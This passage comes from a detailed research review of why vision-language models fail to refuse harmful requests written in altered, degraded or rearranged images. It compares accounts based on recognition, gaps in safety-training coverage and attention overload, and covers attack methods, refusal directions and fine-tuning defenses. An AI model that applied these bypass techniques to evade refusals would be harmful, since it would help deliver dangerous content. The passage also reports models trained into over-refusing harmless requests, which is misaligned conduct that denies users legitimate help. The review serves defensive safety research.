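These two possibilities have very different consequences for refusal. The figures in the next table are based on the assumption that the model understood every request at medium strength and refused only requests it had understood. In the middle column, recognition falls by 9%, as the intent score does. In the last column, competence stays constant and recognition accounts for the rest of the fall. All three columns match the published refusal rate and ASR for their strength.

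| | Medium | Strong, if recognition falls by 9% | Strong, if competence is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, I | 100% | 91% | 32% |
| Refusal of understood requests, r | 36% | 19% | 55% |
| Competence, q | 89% | 17% | 89% |

If recognition collapsed, the model became more likely to refuse the requests it did understand, and its overall refusal rate halved only because it understood fewer requests. A falling refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show that refusal triggering has weakened, and this sweep can't show whether it has at high strengths.

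### Answers that miss the request

The middle column requires competence to fall from 89% to 17% in one step. Work on typed jailbreaks shows that large losses of competence are possible. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier scoring methods overstated how well jailbreaks worked because they gave too much credit to useless answers. It also found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable.

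The usefulness of a harmful answer is hard to grade because researchers are reluctant to publish answer keys for dangerous tasks. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics. They then used existing jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the answers against known solutions. The jailbreaks overcame the refusals, but accuracy on mathematics fell by as much as 92%. Marking against known solutions comes close to measuring q directly.

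Neither result gives a value of q for altered images. Typed jailbreaks often add an elaborate scenario or an unusual format that can distract the model from the task. An altered image can spoil an answer just by making the model misread one important word. Such an error also makes recognition harder to separate from competence, because a model that reads the topic of a request but misses a detail may understand enough to refuse but not enough to answer usefully.

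In the sweep, refusals fall by 22 points between unaltered and medium strength, while most unrefused replies still succeed. This is a point in favour of the two-factor account. A model needs only the gist of a request to refuse it but needs the details to give a useful answer, so poor legibility alone would more likely produce vague answers and continued refusals.

### Asking the models what they understood

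Zhou and colleagues also tried to measure recognition separately from refusal, using rearranged images on GPT-4o-mini. In one test, the model picked out key phrases from the image alone, and the researchers measured how similar these were to phrases supplied with the dataset. In another, the model labeled the image and its typed question together as harmful or harmless. A third test used the same inputs but let the model reply normally, and the researchers counted refusals.

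| GPT-4o-mini | Unaltered | Mild | Medium | Strong | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key phrases | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.238 | 0.224 | 0.215 |
| Labelled harmful | 38.8% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 35.9% | 34.0% |
| Refused | 84.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 65.5% | 63.1% |

At mild strength, the refusal rate falls by nearly 11 points, while the two recognition measures barely change. At the strongest level, both recognition measures fall by 11–12% from their starting values, and the refusal rate falls by 25%. The two-factor account predicts this pattern.

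But the recognition measures have serious problems. All the unaltered inputs came from a collection of harmful requests, yet GPT-4o-mini labelled only 38.8% of them harmful and refused 84.1%. The labels therefore don't measure the recognition that leads to refusal. Either the model refuses for reasons that its labels don't capture, or the labelling test misses much of what it recognises.

Refusals may also have affected the labelling test. A cautious model can decline to answer even when asked only whether a request is harmful. Zhou and colleagues define accuracy as the percentage of correct "harmful" responses and describe no separate category for declined questions. Under that definition, a refusal counts as an error, even if the model refused because it recognised the harm.

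The GPT-5 results suggest that this happened. GPT-5 labelled 5.6% of unaltered inputs and 21.6% of mildly altered ones as harmful, and its phrase similarity was also highest at mild strength. Cutting up an image is unlikely to make it easier to understand. A more plausible explanation for the higher scores is that GPT-5 declined most of the questions about unaltered images and answered more of them once the images were altered.

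The same problem could make GPT-4o-mini's recognition look stable when it was falling. Suppose the model refused to answer half the labelling questions about unaltered images and a third of those about mildly altered ones. The reported scores of 38.8% and 37.6% would then mean that it got 78% and 56% of the questions it answered right. These refusal rates are invented, but they show that a stable score can hide a fall of more than 20 points. Reporting refusals separately would solve the problem.

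Another limitation is that the typed question was the same for every version of an image, so part of the request's meaning remained intact however much the researchers rearranged the picture. The phrase test avoided this by using the image alone, but its similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline score for unrelated images. If that baseline were 0.20, for example, the fall from 0.243 to 0.215 would remove nearly two-thirds of the similarity above it.

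Asking the model whether an input is harmful may also prompt a judgement that it doesn't make when it simply replies. Even a perfect labelling score would show that the model can recognise harm when asked, but not that it does so before it answers or refuses.

A cleaner test keeps the harmful request as typed text and changes only the accompanying image. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* includes this comparison for ten models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful typed requests without an image but only 76.9% when a harmful image came with them. The text was equally legible in both conditions, so a failure to read it can't explain the difference. In about half of the cases where refusal turned into compliance, the model referred to the image before complying, which suggests the image changed how it interpreted the request.

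The effect isn't general. Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the harmful requests in every condition, and Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose from 85.6% to between 88% and 99% with an image, even a blank one. Adding a picture also differs from altering the image that contains the request. The comparison shows that refusal can weaken while a request stays readable, but not that mild alteration weakens refusal in this way.

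### Harm and refusal inside text-only models

Recognition can outlast refusal only if a model handles the two at least partly separately. The best evidence that models do this comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Jiachen Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studied three text-only models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2).

Chat software wraps a user's message in special markers before passing it to a model. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole input, which comes after the closing markers. Hidden states at either position can contain information from the entire request. When the researchers left out the closing markers, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2. This suggested that the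 models make part of the refusal decision while processing those markers.

To find out what each position encodes, the researchers averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the hidden state **h** of a new request:

score = cos(**h**, **μ**_refused harmful) − cos(**h**, **μ**_accepted harmless)

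Here **μ** is an average hidden state, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A positive score means the new request is closer to the refused harmful ones.

The model's mistakes help show whether a token carries information about harm or refusal, because the two predict different groups for these requests. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless group. At the last token of the whole input, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them. The last instruction token therefore mainly carries information about harm, while the final token mainly carries information about refusal.

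Jiachen Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the models use these signals. They calculated a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from the differences between the group averages and added each to the hidden states of harmless requests. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction added and up to 100% with the refusal direction. To distinguish the two effects, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, for which the correct answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", because it changed the model's judgement of the request. Adding the refusal direction mostly made the model more likely to say no, so the answer generally stayed "No", which also resembles a refusal.

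Later work on text-only models is consistent with this view. *HARC* (2026) used the same two positions and found that the two directions differ most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model and found that its harm direction was almost perpendicular to the change in hidden states that accompanies refusal, with absolute cosine similarities of at most 0.10 at every layer. The harm signal was strongest at layer 9, while the refusal change grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The study uses this separation to explain how a model can detect harm in several languages but refuse unevenly across them. Translating a request, like altering an image, changes the form of the request but not its meaning. Detection still varied somewhat across languages, with a stronger harm signal in English than in the Indic languages tested.

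*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) tracked harm and refusal signals while models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Harm was detectable above chance at every position the study sampled, but strong refusal signals were concentrated at the start of the final answer.

Recognition can outlast refusal because the two have separate signals, but a jailbreak can also weaken recognition. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that some typed jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high, as the two-factor account predicts. When requests were reworded persuasively, the harm signal sometimes indicated that they were harmless.

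They also used the harm signal as a detector. Among harmful requests that a model had accepted, it identified 93.9% on Llama 2 but only 59.3% on Llama 3 and 54.6% on Qwen2, both newer models. They set the detector's threshold at zero without tuning it, so some of the requests it missed may have carried a weak harm signal. Even so, these figures give little reason to assume that a model which answers a harmful request has recognised the harm.

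### Two scores at swapped positions

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same separation in a VLM, using two scores from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL. Their intent score compares the hidden states of the original request *x* and its altered version *x*ₛ at the last token of the whole input, then averages over the model's L layers:

Intent score = (1/L) Σ cos(**h**ₗ(x), **h**ₗ(xₛ))

A score close to 1 means the alteration hardly changed the hidden states, which they interpret as preserved recognition. For the refusal score, they take the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction and pass it through the part of the model that normally predicts the next token. They measure how similar the result is to a list of words typical of refusals, again averaging over the layers.

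They cite Jiachen Zhao and colleagues for the choice of positions but report the result backwards. The cited paper reports harm at the last instruction token and refusal at the last token of the whole input, and *HARC* describes the finding the same way.

The intent score therefore comes from the position where refusal information dominates. If it falls, the refusal signal may have weakened, rather than the model's recognition of intent. If it stays high, the model's refusal state may not have changed, which would be evidence against the view that understanding outlasts refusal. The refusal score comes from a position before the closing markers, where the model has not finished forming its refusal and must next predict one of those markers, not the first word of the reply.

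Swapping the positions would not fully fix the intent score, because overall similarity is a poor measure of harm information. Suppose a hidden state has length 10, and the part that carries harm has length 1 and is perpendicular to the rest. Removing that part would still leave a cosine similarity of about 0.995. A change in the lettering could also lower the similarity without affecting the harm information. The 9% fall in the sweep therefore doesn't reliably show how much recognition the model lost. A better measure would track the altered request along a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token.

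The refusal score also cannot have been calculated exactly as described, because its formula compares lists of different lengths. It compares a list that has one number for every token in the vocabulary with the vectors the model uses for words, which in Qwen2.5-VL-7B have 3,584 numbers, far fewer than the vocabulary has tokens.

None of this affects the refusal rates or attack success rates, which come from the model's replies, or the evidence that text-only models represent harm and refusal separately. The hidden-state scores may still show that altered images change the model's internal processing, but they don't show that a VLM still recognizes harm when it fails to refuse.

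Zhou and colleagues also report that judge scores predict which attacks succeed, with an AUC of 0.961. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The high AUC is less informative than it looks, because scoring a reply for refusal already largely settles whether it is a success. For unaltered images in the lettering sweep, essentially all replies are either refusals or successes, so knowing which were refusals would give an AUC close to 1, whatever had caused the model to refuse.

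The same high AUC could appear if safety training covered too few kinds of input, or if the harm signal arrived too late to affect the reply. To get evidence about the mechanism, researchers would have to measure something before the reply and show that changing it changes the outcome. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues did both for typed requests when they added the harmfulness and refusal directions to the hidden states.

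## The view that safety training covers too few kinds of input

A model may stop refusing harmful requests while it can still understand them, because pretraining covered far more kinds of image than safety training did. A mildly altered image still resembles many of the images used in pretraining, so the model can read the request, but it resembles few of those used in safety training, so the model is less likely to refuse. A strongly altered image is unlike the images in either set, so the model can't read the request and the jailbreak fails.

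This explanation accounts for both sides of the weak-OOD curve and fits the LLaVA-1.5 comparison. It also suggests adding altered harmful images to the safety data as a fix, so researchers can test part of the explanation by training models.

### Two distances

Zhou and colleagues express the idea as two conditions on an altered image. They use a fixed feature extractor φ, the pretrained part of the model that turns an input into a vector, and define the distance from an input *x* to a dataset D as

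dist(x, D) = min over z in D of [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(z))]

This is the distance to the single most similar example in the dataset. It runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). If *x* is the original harmful input and *x′* the altered one, the conditions are

dist(x′, D_pre) ≤ dist(x, D_pre) + δ₁

dist(x′, D_safe) ≥ dist(x, D_safe) + δ₂

where D_pre is the pretraining data, D_safe is the safety data, δ₁ is small and δ₂ is larger than δ₁. In words, the alteration may move the input only slightly further from the pretraining data, and must move it a good deal further from the safety data.

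As an invented example, suppose an unaltered image is at a distance of 0.05 from the pretraining data and 0.10 from the safety data, and the thresholds are δ₁ = 0.02 and δ₂ = 0.10. A mild alteration that changes the distances to 0.06 and 0.25 meets both conditions. A strong alteration that changes them to 0.40 and 0.50 fails the first condition.

Nobody outside the companies can calculate either distance for GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Doubao, because the training data are proprietary. Qwen2.5-VL's weights are public, but its training data are not. Zhou and colleagues argue that safety data rarely include visually unusual text because developers have concentrated on common kinds of attack, and that a small safety set generalises weakly anyway. Both claims are plausible, but outsiders haven't seen the datasets.

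The definition would be hard to apply even if the data were available. A set of 30 million images will usually contain a closer match than a set of 2,000, even if both sample the same kinds of image, so a fair comparison would need samples of equal size. The result also depends on the feature extractor φ. If pretraining has led the extractor to give a creased sign almost the same features as a flat one, the creased sign also stays close to the safety data and the second condition fails.

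The conditions also describe only inputs. They imply a rise in jailbreak success only if refusal weakens with distance from the safety data and comprehension weakens with distance from the pretraining data. Zhou and colleagues offer some indirect support for the second assumption. Scrambling the order of the words, which seldom happens in pretraining images, raised jailbreak success on all six models they tested when the lettering was standard and lowered it on all six when the lettering was already irregular. This would be expected if the two changes together took the input too far from the pretraining data, but scrambled words in irregular lettering are harder to understand under any theory.

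### Mismatched generalization in text-only models

This view comes from research on text jailbreaks. In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues (2023) proposed two ways in which safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt puts the model's training to be helpful in conflict with its training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalization, where the abilities a model gains in pretraining extend to inputs that its safety training doesn't cover. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey, describes the mismatch as occurring on rare, "long-tail" inputs and applies the distinction between the two failures to models that take images.

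The resolution study by Song and colleagues involved both failures. Its role-play wrapper sets helpfulness against safety, while its degraded images may be a case of mismatched generalization. The large increases appeared only when the study combined the two, so gaps in safety training's coverage can't fully explain them.

The early examples came from typed prompts. Researchers found that some models refused a harmful request in English but answered it in a language with little safety data. Others found that small random changes to a request's characters could get it past a model that refused the clean version. Like mild image alterations, translation and character changes alter a request's form but leave its meaning mostly recoverable. These studies also share two problems with the image studies. A model that performs poorly in a language may give useless answers, and random changes give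 an attacker many tries at the same request.

Later work has refined this idea but not fully settled it. The multilingual results in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* suggest that poor coverage may affect the refusal step more than the recognition of harm. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as prone to overfitting to the patterns in its limited data. It tests combinations of attack techniques that a model resists individually, on the hypothesis that combining them moves the input outside what safety training covers. But combinations also make a prompt more complicated, so their success could have other causes.

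*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of gap in safety data. It uses "mismatched generalization" for content that is in the pretraining data but absent from the safety data, and "lack of robustness" for content that has some examples in the safety data but too few. Mild image alterations could belong to either category. If a safety set already includes text in images, it probably has few examples of slightly irregular lettering, and adding more varied ones might be enough. A form that is missing entirely needs examples of its own. According to the paper, preference data can't feasibly cover everything in pretraining, which would mean that developers can't close the gap by listing every kind of input.

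### From typed text to pictures

The largest gap in safety training may be requests conveyed through pictures. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues tested six leading VLMs with four methods that convey harmful intent visually (*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, ICML 2026). In their clearest comparison, they encoded requests as symbols, once in a picture and once in equivalent text. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the picture version succeeded 40.9% of the time and the text version 10.7%. They conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to pictures.

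This comparison is better than one between typed words and an image of the same words, because the model has to decode the request in both versions. But it covers only one model and one method, chosen as a striking case, so the typical gap may be smaller. The lay summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* also describes the text result as an 89% refusal rate, but that figure includes every attempt that didn't succeed. If the model failed to decode some of the text versions, part of the gap is a difference in comprehension.

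Zhou and colleagues' baselines include a plainer comparison between requests typed next to a blank image and the same requests written in an ordinary image. On the 2,000 requests of RedTeam-2K, the ASR on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1% to 7% for typed requests and 13% to 18% for requests written in an image. GPT-5's ASR rose only from 0.35% to 0.50%. On the 200 requests of HarmBench, another public collection, the ASR on the first four models changed by no more than 3 points, and it fell on two of them. Putting a request in an image therefore raises the ASR for some models and some requests, but has little or no such effect for others. Even where the gap was largest, more than four in five requests failed, so much of the refusal learned from text seems to carry over to images.

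Azulay and colleagues recommend checking the model's answer instead of the request. They found that a text classifier applied to the answers caught the vast majority of successful attacks. A harmful answer is ordinary text whatever form the request took, so this kind of filter doesn't depend on how many kinds of input the safety training covered.

### Fine-tuning on altered images

If missing examples cause the weakness, supplying them should repair it. The revised paper by Zhou and colleagues includes a pilot of this kind on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They made two new versions of the model from the same starting point. One learned to refuse 500 harmful requests written in images with standard lettering, and the other learned to refuse 500 written in irregular lettering. They then tested all three versions on 50 new requests in each form, and on 50 rearranged images from MM-SafetyBench. The ASRs were:

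| Test | Original model | Trained on standard lettering | Trained on irregular lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lettering | 48% | 2% | 8% |
| Irregular lettering | 60% | 26% | 4% |
| Rearranged images | 50% | 32% | 30% |

Training nearly eliminated successful attacks of the kind the model had trained on. The protection carried over well to the other kind of lettering but less well to rearranged images. The judge's severity scores follow the same pattern, with scores for rearranged images falling only from 3.03 to 2.18 and 2.10. Zhou and colleagues read this as evidence that the fix depends on which kinds of input the training covers.

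The results for lettering are large enough to be convincing despite the small samples. The smaller of the two carry-over effects, a fall from 60% to 26%, is about 3.7 standard errors. The result for rearranged images is much less certain. Of the 50 attacks, 25 succeeded against the original model, 16 against the model trained on standard lettering and 15 against the one trained on irregular lettering. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from −1 to 37 points with standard lettering and from 1 to 39 with irregular lettering. These ranges are wide enough that training may have made almost no difference to rearranged images or removed most of the problem.

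All three models were tested on the same 50 images, which a paired test would take into account, but its result depends on how the outcome for each image changed, and the published totals don't show this. For example, the fall from 25 successes to 15 has an exact paired p-value of 0.002 if ten successes became failures and nothing else changed, but 0.15 if all 25 successes became failures and 15 earlier failures became successes.

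This test also differs from the others in its source material, not only in the alteration. The rearranged images come from a different collection, and their harmful content was in picture form from the start. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and call the test out-of-family, not a controlled comparison of the same content.

The pilot's main gap is that it has no control model trained to refuse the same requests in clean, typed form. Training on five hundred extra refusals could make a model more inclined to refuse in general, whatever form the requests took. If training on typed requests also lowered the ASR on irregular lettering to around 4%, the form of the training examples would not explain the drop. If the ASR stayed near 60%, coverage would be the natural explanation.

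The model trained on standard lettering partly fills the gap, because standard lettering was the "unaltered" level in the earlier lettering sweep. It still let through 13 of 50 attacks in irregular lettering, compared with 2 for the model trained on irregular lettering. The amount of refusal training can't easily explain this 22-point difference, which is about 3.2 standard errors, since both models had 500 examples. The model trained on irregular lettering could happen to be stricter overall, but then it should also have done better on standard lettering. It did slightly worse, though only by 4 successful attacks to 1. The irregular version also involves rewording each request beforehand, and the paper doesn't state that the two training sets used the same 500 requests.

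Zhou and colleagues mixed harmless examples from VLGuard into the training to limit over-refusal, but they report no test of whether this worked. Neither model refused everything, since about 30% of attacks with rearranged images still succeeded. A model could still have learned to refuse most images that contain writing. It would then score well on both kinds of lettering but refuse harmless requests, such as reading a receipt.

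That risk is serious in practice. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning on VLGuard raised a Qwen3-VL model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 21% to 95%.

### Safety training with noisy images

In an earlier study, *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025), Wang, Zuo and colleagues compared two kinds of safety fine-tuning on three older VLMs. One was ordinary fine-tuning on VLGuard, and the other used their own dataset, Robust-VLGuard, with random pixel noise added to most of the training images. They tested each model on 1,200 typed prompts that tend to draw toxic text, accompanied by a clean or a noisy image. They counted an attack as successful when a classifier rated the reply as toxic.

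| Model and training | Clean image | Noisy image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2, original | 50.5% | 57.2% | +6.7 |
| InternVL2, VLGuard | 27.7% | 39.9% | +12.2 |
| InternVL2, Robust-VLGuard | 29.9% | 34.5% | +4.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 57.7% | 60.1% | +2.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VLGuard | 50.3% | 52.3% | +2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Robust-VLGuard | 43.6% | 42.3% | −1.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, original | 34.8% | 44.1% | +9.3 |
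| MiniGPT-4, VLGuard | 41.3% | 43.7% | +2.4 |
| MiniGPT-4, Robust-VLGuard | 16.0% | 16.5% | +0.5 |

The results for InternVL2 are much as the coverage view predicts. Ordinary safety training with VLGuard helped more with clean images than with noisy ones, so the gap between the two rates grew from 6.7 to 12.2 points, while Robust-VLGuard reduced it to 4.6. But the growth is only about two standard errors, and VLGuard didn't help more with clean images on the other two models. It lowered both rates by about the same amount on LLaVA-1.5 and made the clean result worse on MiniGPT-4.

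Robust-VLGuard left the smallest difference on all three models, but it differs from VLGuard in more than the added noise. VLGuard training used 3,000 safety examples, while Robust-VLGuard has 2,000, half of them text instructions from another dataset. Some of these instructions are paired with random, unrelated images and others have no image. The harmless examples also have longer, rewritten answers. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of noise from the effect of better data. The numbers also measure toxic replies, which are different from harmful answers to requests the model should refuse, so they are weak evidence about whether refusals are triggered.

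Wang and colleagues measured general usefulness on a standard test of image understanding. InternVL2's score with clean images fell from 59.9 to 56.2 after training on Robust-VLGuard, and to 42.9 after training on VLGuard, which they describe as over-defensive. They trained only the vision encoder, so the repair may have worked by making the encoder's output for noisy images more like its output for clean ones, without teaching the language model to refuse anything new.

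In a second experiment in the same paper, the noise-trained models were still vulnerable to image changes calculated to defeat safety training. On InternVL2, these changes raised the jailbreak success rate to 70.6%, about twice the rate with random noise. Wang and colleagues then passed the images through a diffusion model, which turned the calculated changes into something close to random noise, and the rate fell to 33.4%. On the noise-trained MiniGPT-4, the same step lowered the rate to 13.6%. On the original MiniGPT-4, which had no noise training, the rate fell only to about 45%, roughly its rate for ordinary noisy images. So a developer can sometimes make an unfamiliar input resemble those that safety training covers, instead of extending the training. But part of the benefit must come from destroying the calculated changes, which a slightly unusual image doesn't contain.

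### Changing the form of the answer

The most careful test of coverage so far varies the form of the answer rather than the image. VLMs can answer some questions by marking a place in the image with a point or a box, which software or a robot can then act on. Shayegani and colleagues built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair used the same image and question, but one asked for an answer in words and the other asked for a location.

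Across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average refusal rate was 44% to 76% for requests for answers in words and 13% to 19% for requests for locations, depending on the type of harm. Every model refused requests for locations less often for every type of harm. The image was identical in both conditions, so a failure to read it can't explain the gap. One model, VisionReasoner-7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. On questions that invited a stereotype, its reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, but it marked a target in more than 99% of its answers.

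Models asked for coordinates may fail to refuse because the answer format gives them no way to do so. Shayegani and colleagues tested this by telling models to refuse harmful requests and giving them placeholder coordinates to signal refusal. Qwen3-VL-8B then refused 39.5% of directly harmful location requests, up from 9.7%, but still well below its refusal rate when asked to answer in words. It also refused 43.7% of comparable harmless questions that asked for answers in words, up from none.

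They then varied the safety training itself. The table shows refusal rates for Qwen3-VL-8B on direct harm, which the training included, and on robot safety, which it did not. The last column gives refusals on MOSSBench, a separate set of harmless requests.

| Safety examples added | Direct harm, words | Direct harm, location | Robot safety, words | Robot safety, location | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
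| None | 78.0% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 4.9% | 15.3% |
| Words only | 86.5% | 1.8% | 63.4% | 3.0% | 27.3% |
| Locations only | 95.6% | 94.2% | 84.8% | 71.3% | 55.0% |
| Both forms | 92.9% | 96.5% | 79.9% | 68.9% | 24.7% |

This design includes the kind of comparison missing from the pilot on altered images. The model trained on words only and the model trained on both forms refuse about the same share of harmless requests, but the first refuses 1.8% of directly harmful location requests and the second refuses 96.5%. A stronger general tendency to refuse can't explain that difference. Refusals learned in words also spread to a new subject, robot safety, but not to a new form of answer.

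The transfer was lopsided, however. Training on locations alone raised refusal in both forms. Some of that increase was clearly general strictness, because the model also refused 55% of harmless requests. Without the last column, this model would look like the best of the four on most of these measures.

The words-only model was also trained on far fewer refusals than the others, because only about one in six of the refused requests in the full mixture asked for words. That could explain a small improvement on locations, but not a decline. The decline more likely happened because the training also included more than 1,500 ordinary location requests, each answered with a location. The model presumably learned from these to always answer such requests with a location.

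Asking for a box instead of a sentence is a bigger and more abrupt change than printing a request in slightly irregular lettering. The experiment shows that safety training can be specific to a form and that adding the missing form can fix this, but not that mildly altered images are a missing form for any particular model.

### Alterations that change little

If safety training contains few altered images of any kind, most alterations that leave an image legible should make jailbreaks succeed more often. But the rotation that Zhou and colleagues tested and the nine alterations that Balakrishnan and colleagues tried raised the success rate little or not at all. A defender of the coverage view can reply that the safety data happened to include such images, or that refusal generalised to them from other examples. Either may be true, but while the training data stay private, the view is hard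 to refute because it can explain a rise in success and the lack of one equally well.

The size of the effect is also a problem for this view. About one in ten of Song and colleagues' requests succeeded without the role-play wrapper. If refusal did not extend to degraded images at all, far more should have succeeded. Refusal seems to weaken, but not disappear, as inputs become less like the safety examples.

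Zhou and colleagues now make weaker claims about this cause than they did at first. In the abstract of their first version, they promise a theoretical argument for the "inevitability" of the mismatch between understanding and refusal, based on the differences between pretraining and safety training. In the introduction, they call the idea a hypothesis but also say that the asymmetry causes the weak-OOD effect. They treat the success of a jailbreak built on the idea as indirect validation, but this is weak support because the same jailbreak could succeed for other reasons.

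The revised version adds the fine-tuning pilot and weakens the claim. It changes the conditions that an effective alteration "must" satisfy to ones it "should" satisfy. It also presents limited coverage as one possible cause among several, and Zhou and colleagues state that their measurements test the trade-off between understanding and refusal, not a unique cause of it. The pilot doesn't establish a unique cause either, because training a model to refuse irregular lettering would probably reduce those attacks whatever had made refusal fail.

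## The view that hard-to-read images crowd out the safety check

Song and colleagues' "cognitive overload" hypothesis attributes these jailbreaks to the difficulty of reading the text, whereas the coverage view attributes them to gaps in the training data. Under the hypothesis, deciphering degraded text takes up so much of a model's processing that it fails to check whether the request is harmful. Song and colleagues compare this to a listener who has to sound out a pun before noticing its second meaning. Sharp text takes little processing, so the check works, and illegible text gives the model no request to answer. Jailbreaks succeed when the model can read the text, but only with difficulty.

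### Attention and depth

A VLM performs the same calculations on every image of a given size, whether the text in it is sharp or degraded, so degraded text can't overload it by using up computation. But its attention and depth are limited. The attention weights that set how much a position draws from each earlier one add up to 1, so more weight on some positions leaves less for the rest. The model also has a fixed number of layers in which to produce each token, and information that first appears at layer 20 can't influence layer 5.

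Song and colleagues appeal to both limits. In the general form of their hypothesis, deciphering the letters draws attention away from the safety check. In the more specific form, the check happens in the early layers, and degraded text delays the harmful meaning until later ones. Suppose the check uses only what is available by layer 8, and the model decodes sharp text by layer 6 but degraded text only by layer 14. The meaning of a degraded request then emerges too late for the check to catch it, though still early enough for the model to answer. The delay would have this effect even if attention were unlimited, so evidence for one form of the hypothesis isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

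The layer limit also applies to each token separately. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can restate the request in ordinary words and process them from the first layer, which should give it a second chance to notice the harm. The versions of Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen3-VL-235B in the resolution study both reason this way, yet their peak ASRs were among the highest of the ten models. The timing account therefore needs an extra assumption, for example that missing the harm at the start also influences the written reasoning.

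### Distraction by other pictures

Yang, Fan and colleagues proposed a related "distraction hypothesis" in *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking* (CVPR 2025). They hypothesised that a complex image weakens the model's defences by giving it more varied tokens to process. They tested this on GPT-4o with 750 harmful requests, placing other pictures around each request in a single image.

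Without the extra pictures, the attack success rate was 18.8%. It was 20.0% when the pictures were random noise, 24.7% when they were copies of one photograph and 43.7% when they were varied photographs. The rise with noise is only 0.6 standard errors. All three sets contained the same number of pictures, so quantity can't explain the differences between them. Yang and colleagues conclude that only pictures that contain enough information distract the model.

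They also offer a measure of distraction. It uses an embedding model called CLIP and adds up the distances between the vectors for the request and all the pictures:

D = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖

This sum of distances measures how varied the input is, not how hard it is for the target model to process, and it can be calculated without running that model. It grows with the number of pictures, because each new one adds more distances. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it tracks the attack success rate only when they change one feature of the image at a time.

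The coverage view can explain the same results. Yang and colleagues designed their images to be out of distribution for safety training, because they reasoned that it mostly uses simple images. A varied collage is both harder to read and less like a simple image, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The distraction account also differs from Song and colleagues' account in where attention should go. Extra pictures should draw attention away from the request. In the resolution study, the image contained only the request, so deciphering it should have drawn attention towards the harmful words. Describing both cases as "overload" leaves open which change in attention causes the failure.

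### Probing for harm layer by layer

Song and colleagues' main evidence for a delay comes from linear probes. They collected 120 harmful and 120 harmless texts, trained one probe per layer on 80% of them and kept the rest for testing. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to images of harmful requests. The probes classified sharp images as harmful from the shallow layers onwards. Degraded images scored much like harmless inputs in the shallow layers and were classified as harmful only in deeper layers.

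In the deeper layers, probes trained only on text still detected signs of harm in images that the models often failed to refuse. This supports the view that a model can recognize harm even when it fails to refuse. The probes' failure in the shallow layers is harder to interpret, because the early hidden states of degraded images may be too unlike those of typed text for the probes to work. A probe trained on degraded images would help to settle this. If it also failed in the shallow layers, those layers would probably not yet represent the harmful meaning.

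It is also unclear what the probes detect. Song and colleagues say in one place that they used the hidden state of the last token of the model's response. A probe at that position could learn to distinguish refusals from answers, and it would then classify a degraded image as harmless because the model had complied. Elsewhere they write only "last-token hidden state", which could mean the last token of the input. But Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that in text-only models, the hidden state at that position mainly carries information about refusal. A low score in the shallow layers could therefore mean that the refusal signal was missing, rather than that the model had failed to recognise harm. This can't easily explain why the deeper probes detected harm, since the models answered many of those requests too.

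Even a delay in reading the text would not be enough to explain the jailbreaks. If text is harder to read, everything it contains should become available later, including its topic and any harmful meaning. The delay matters only if the model has already finished its safety check by then.

### Where the check takes place

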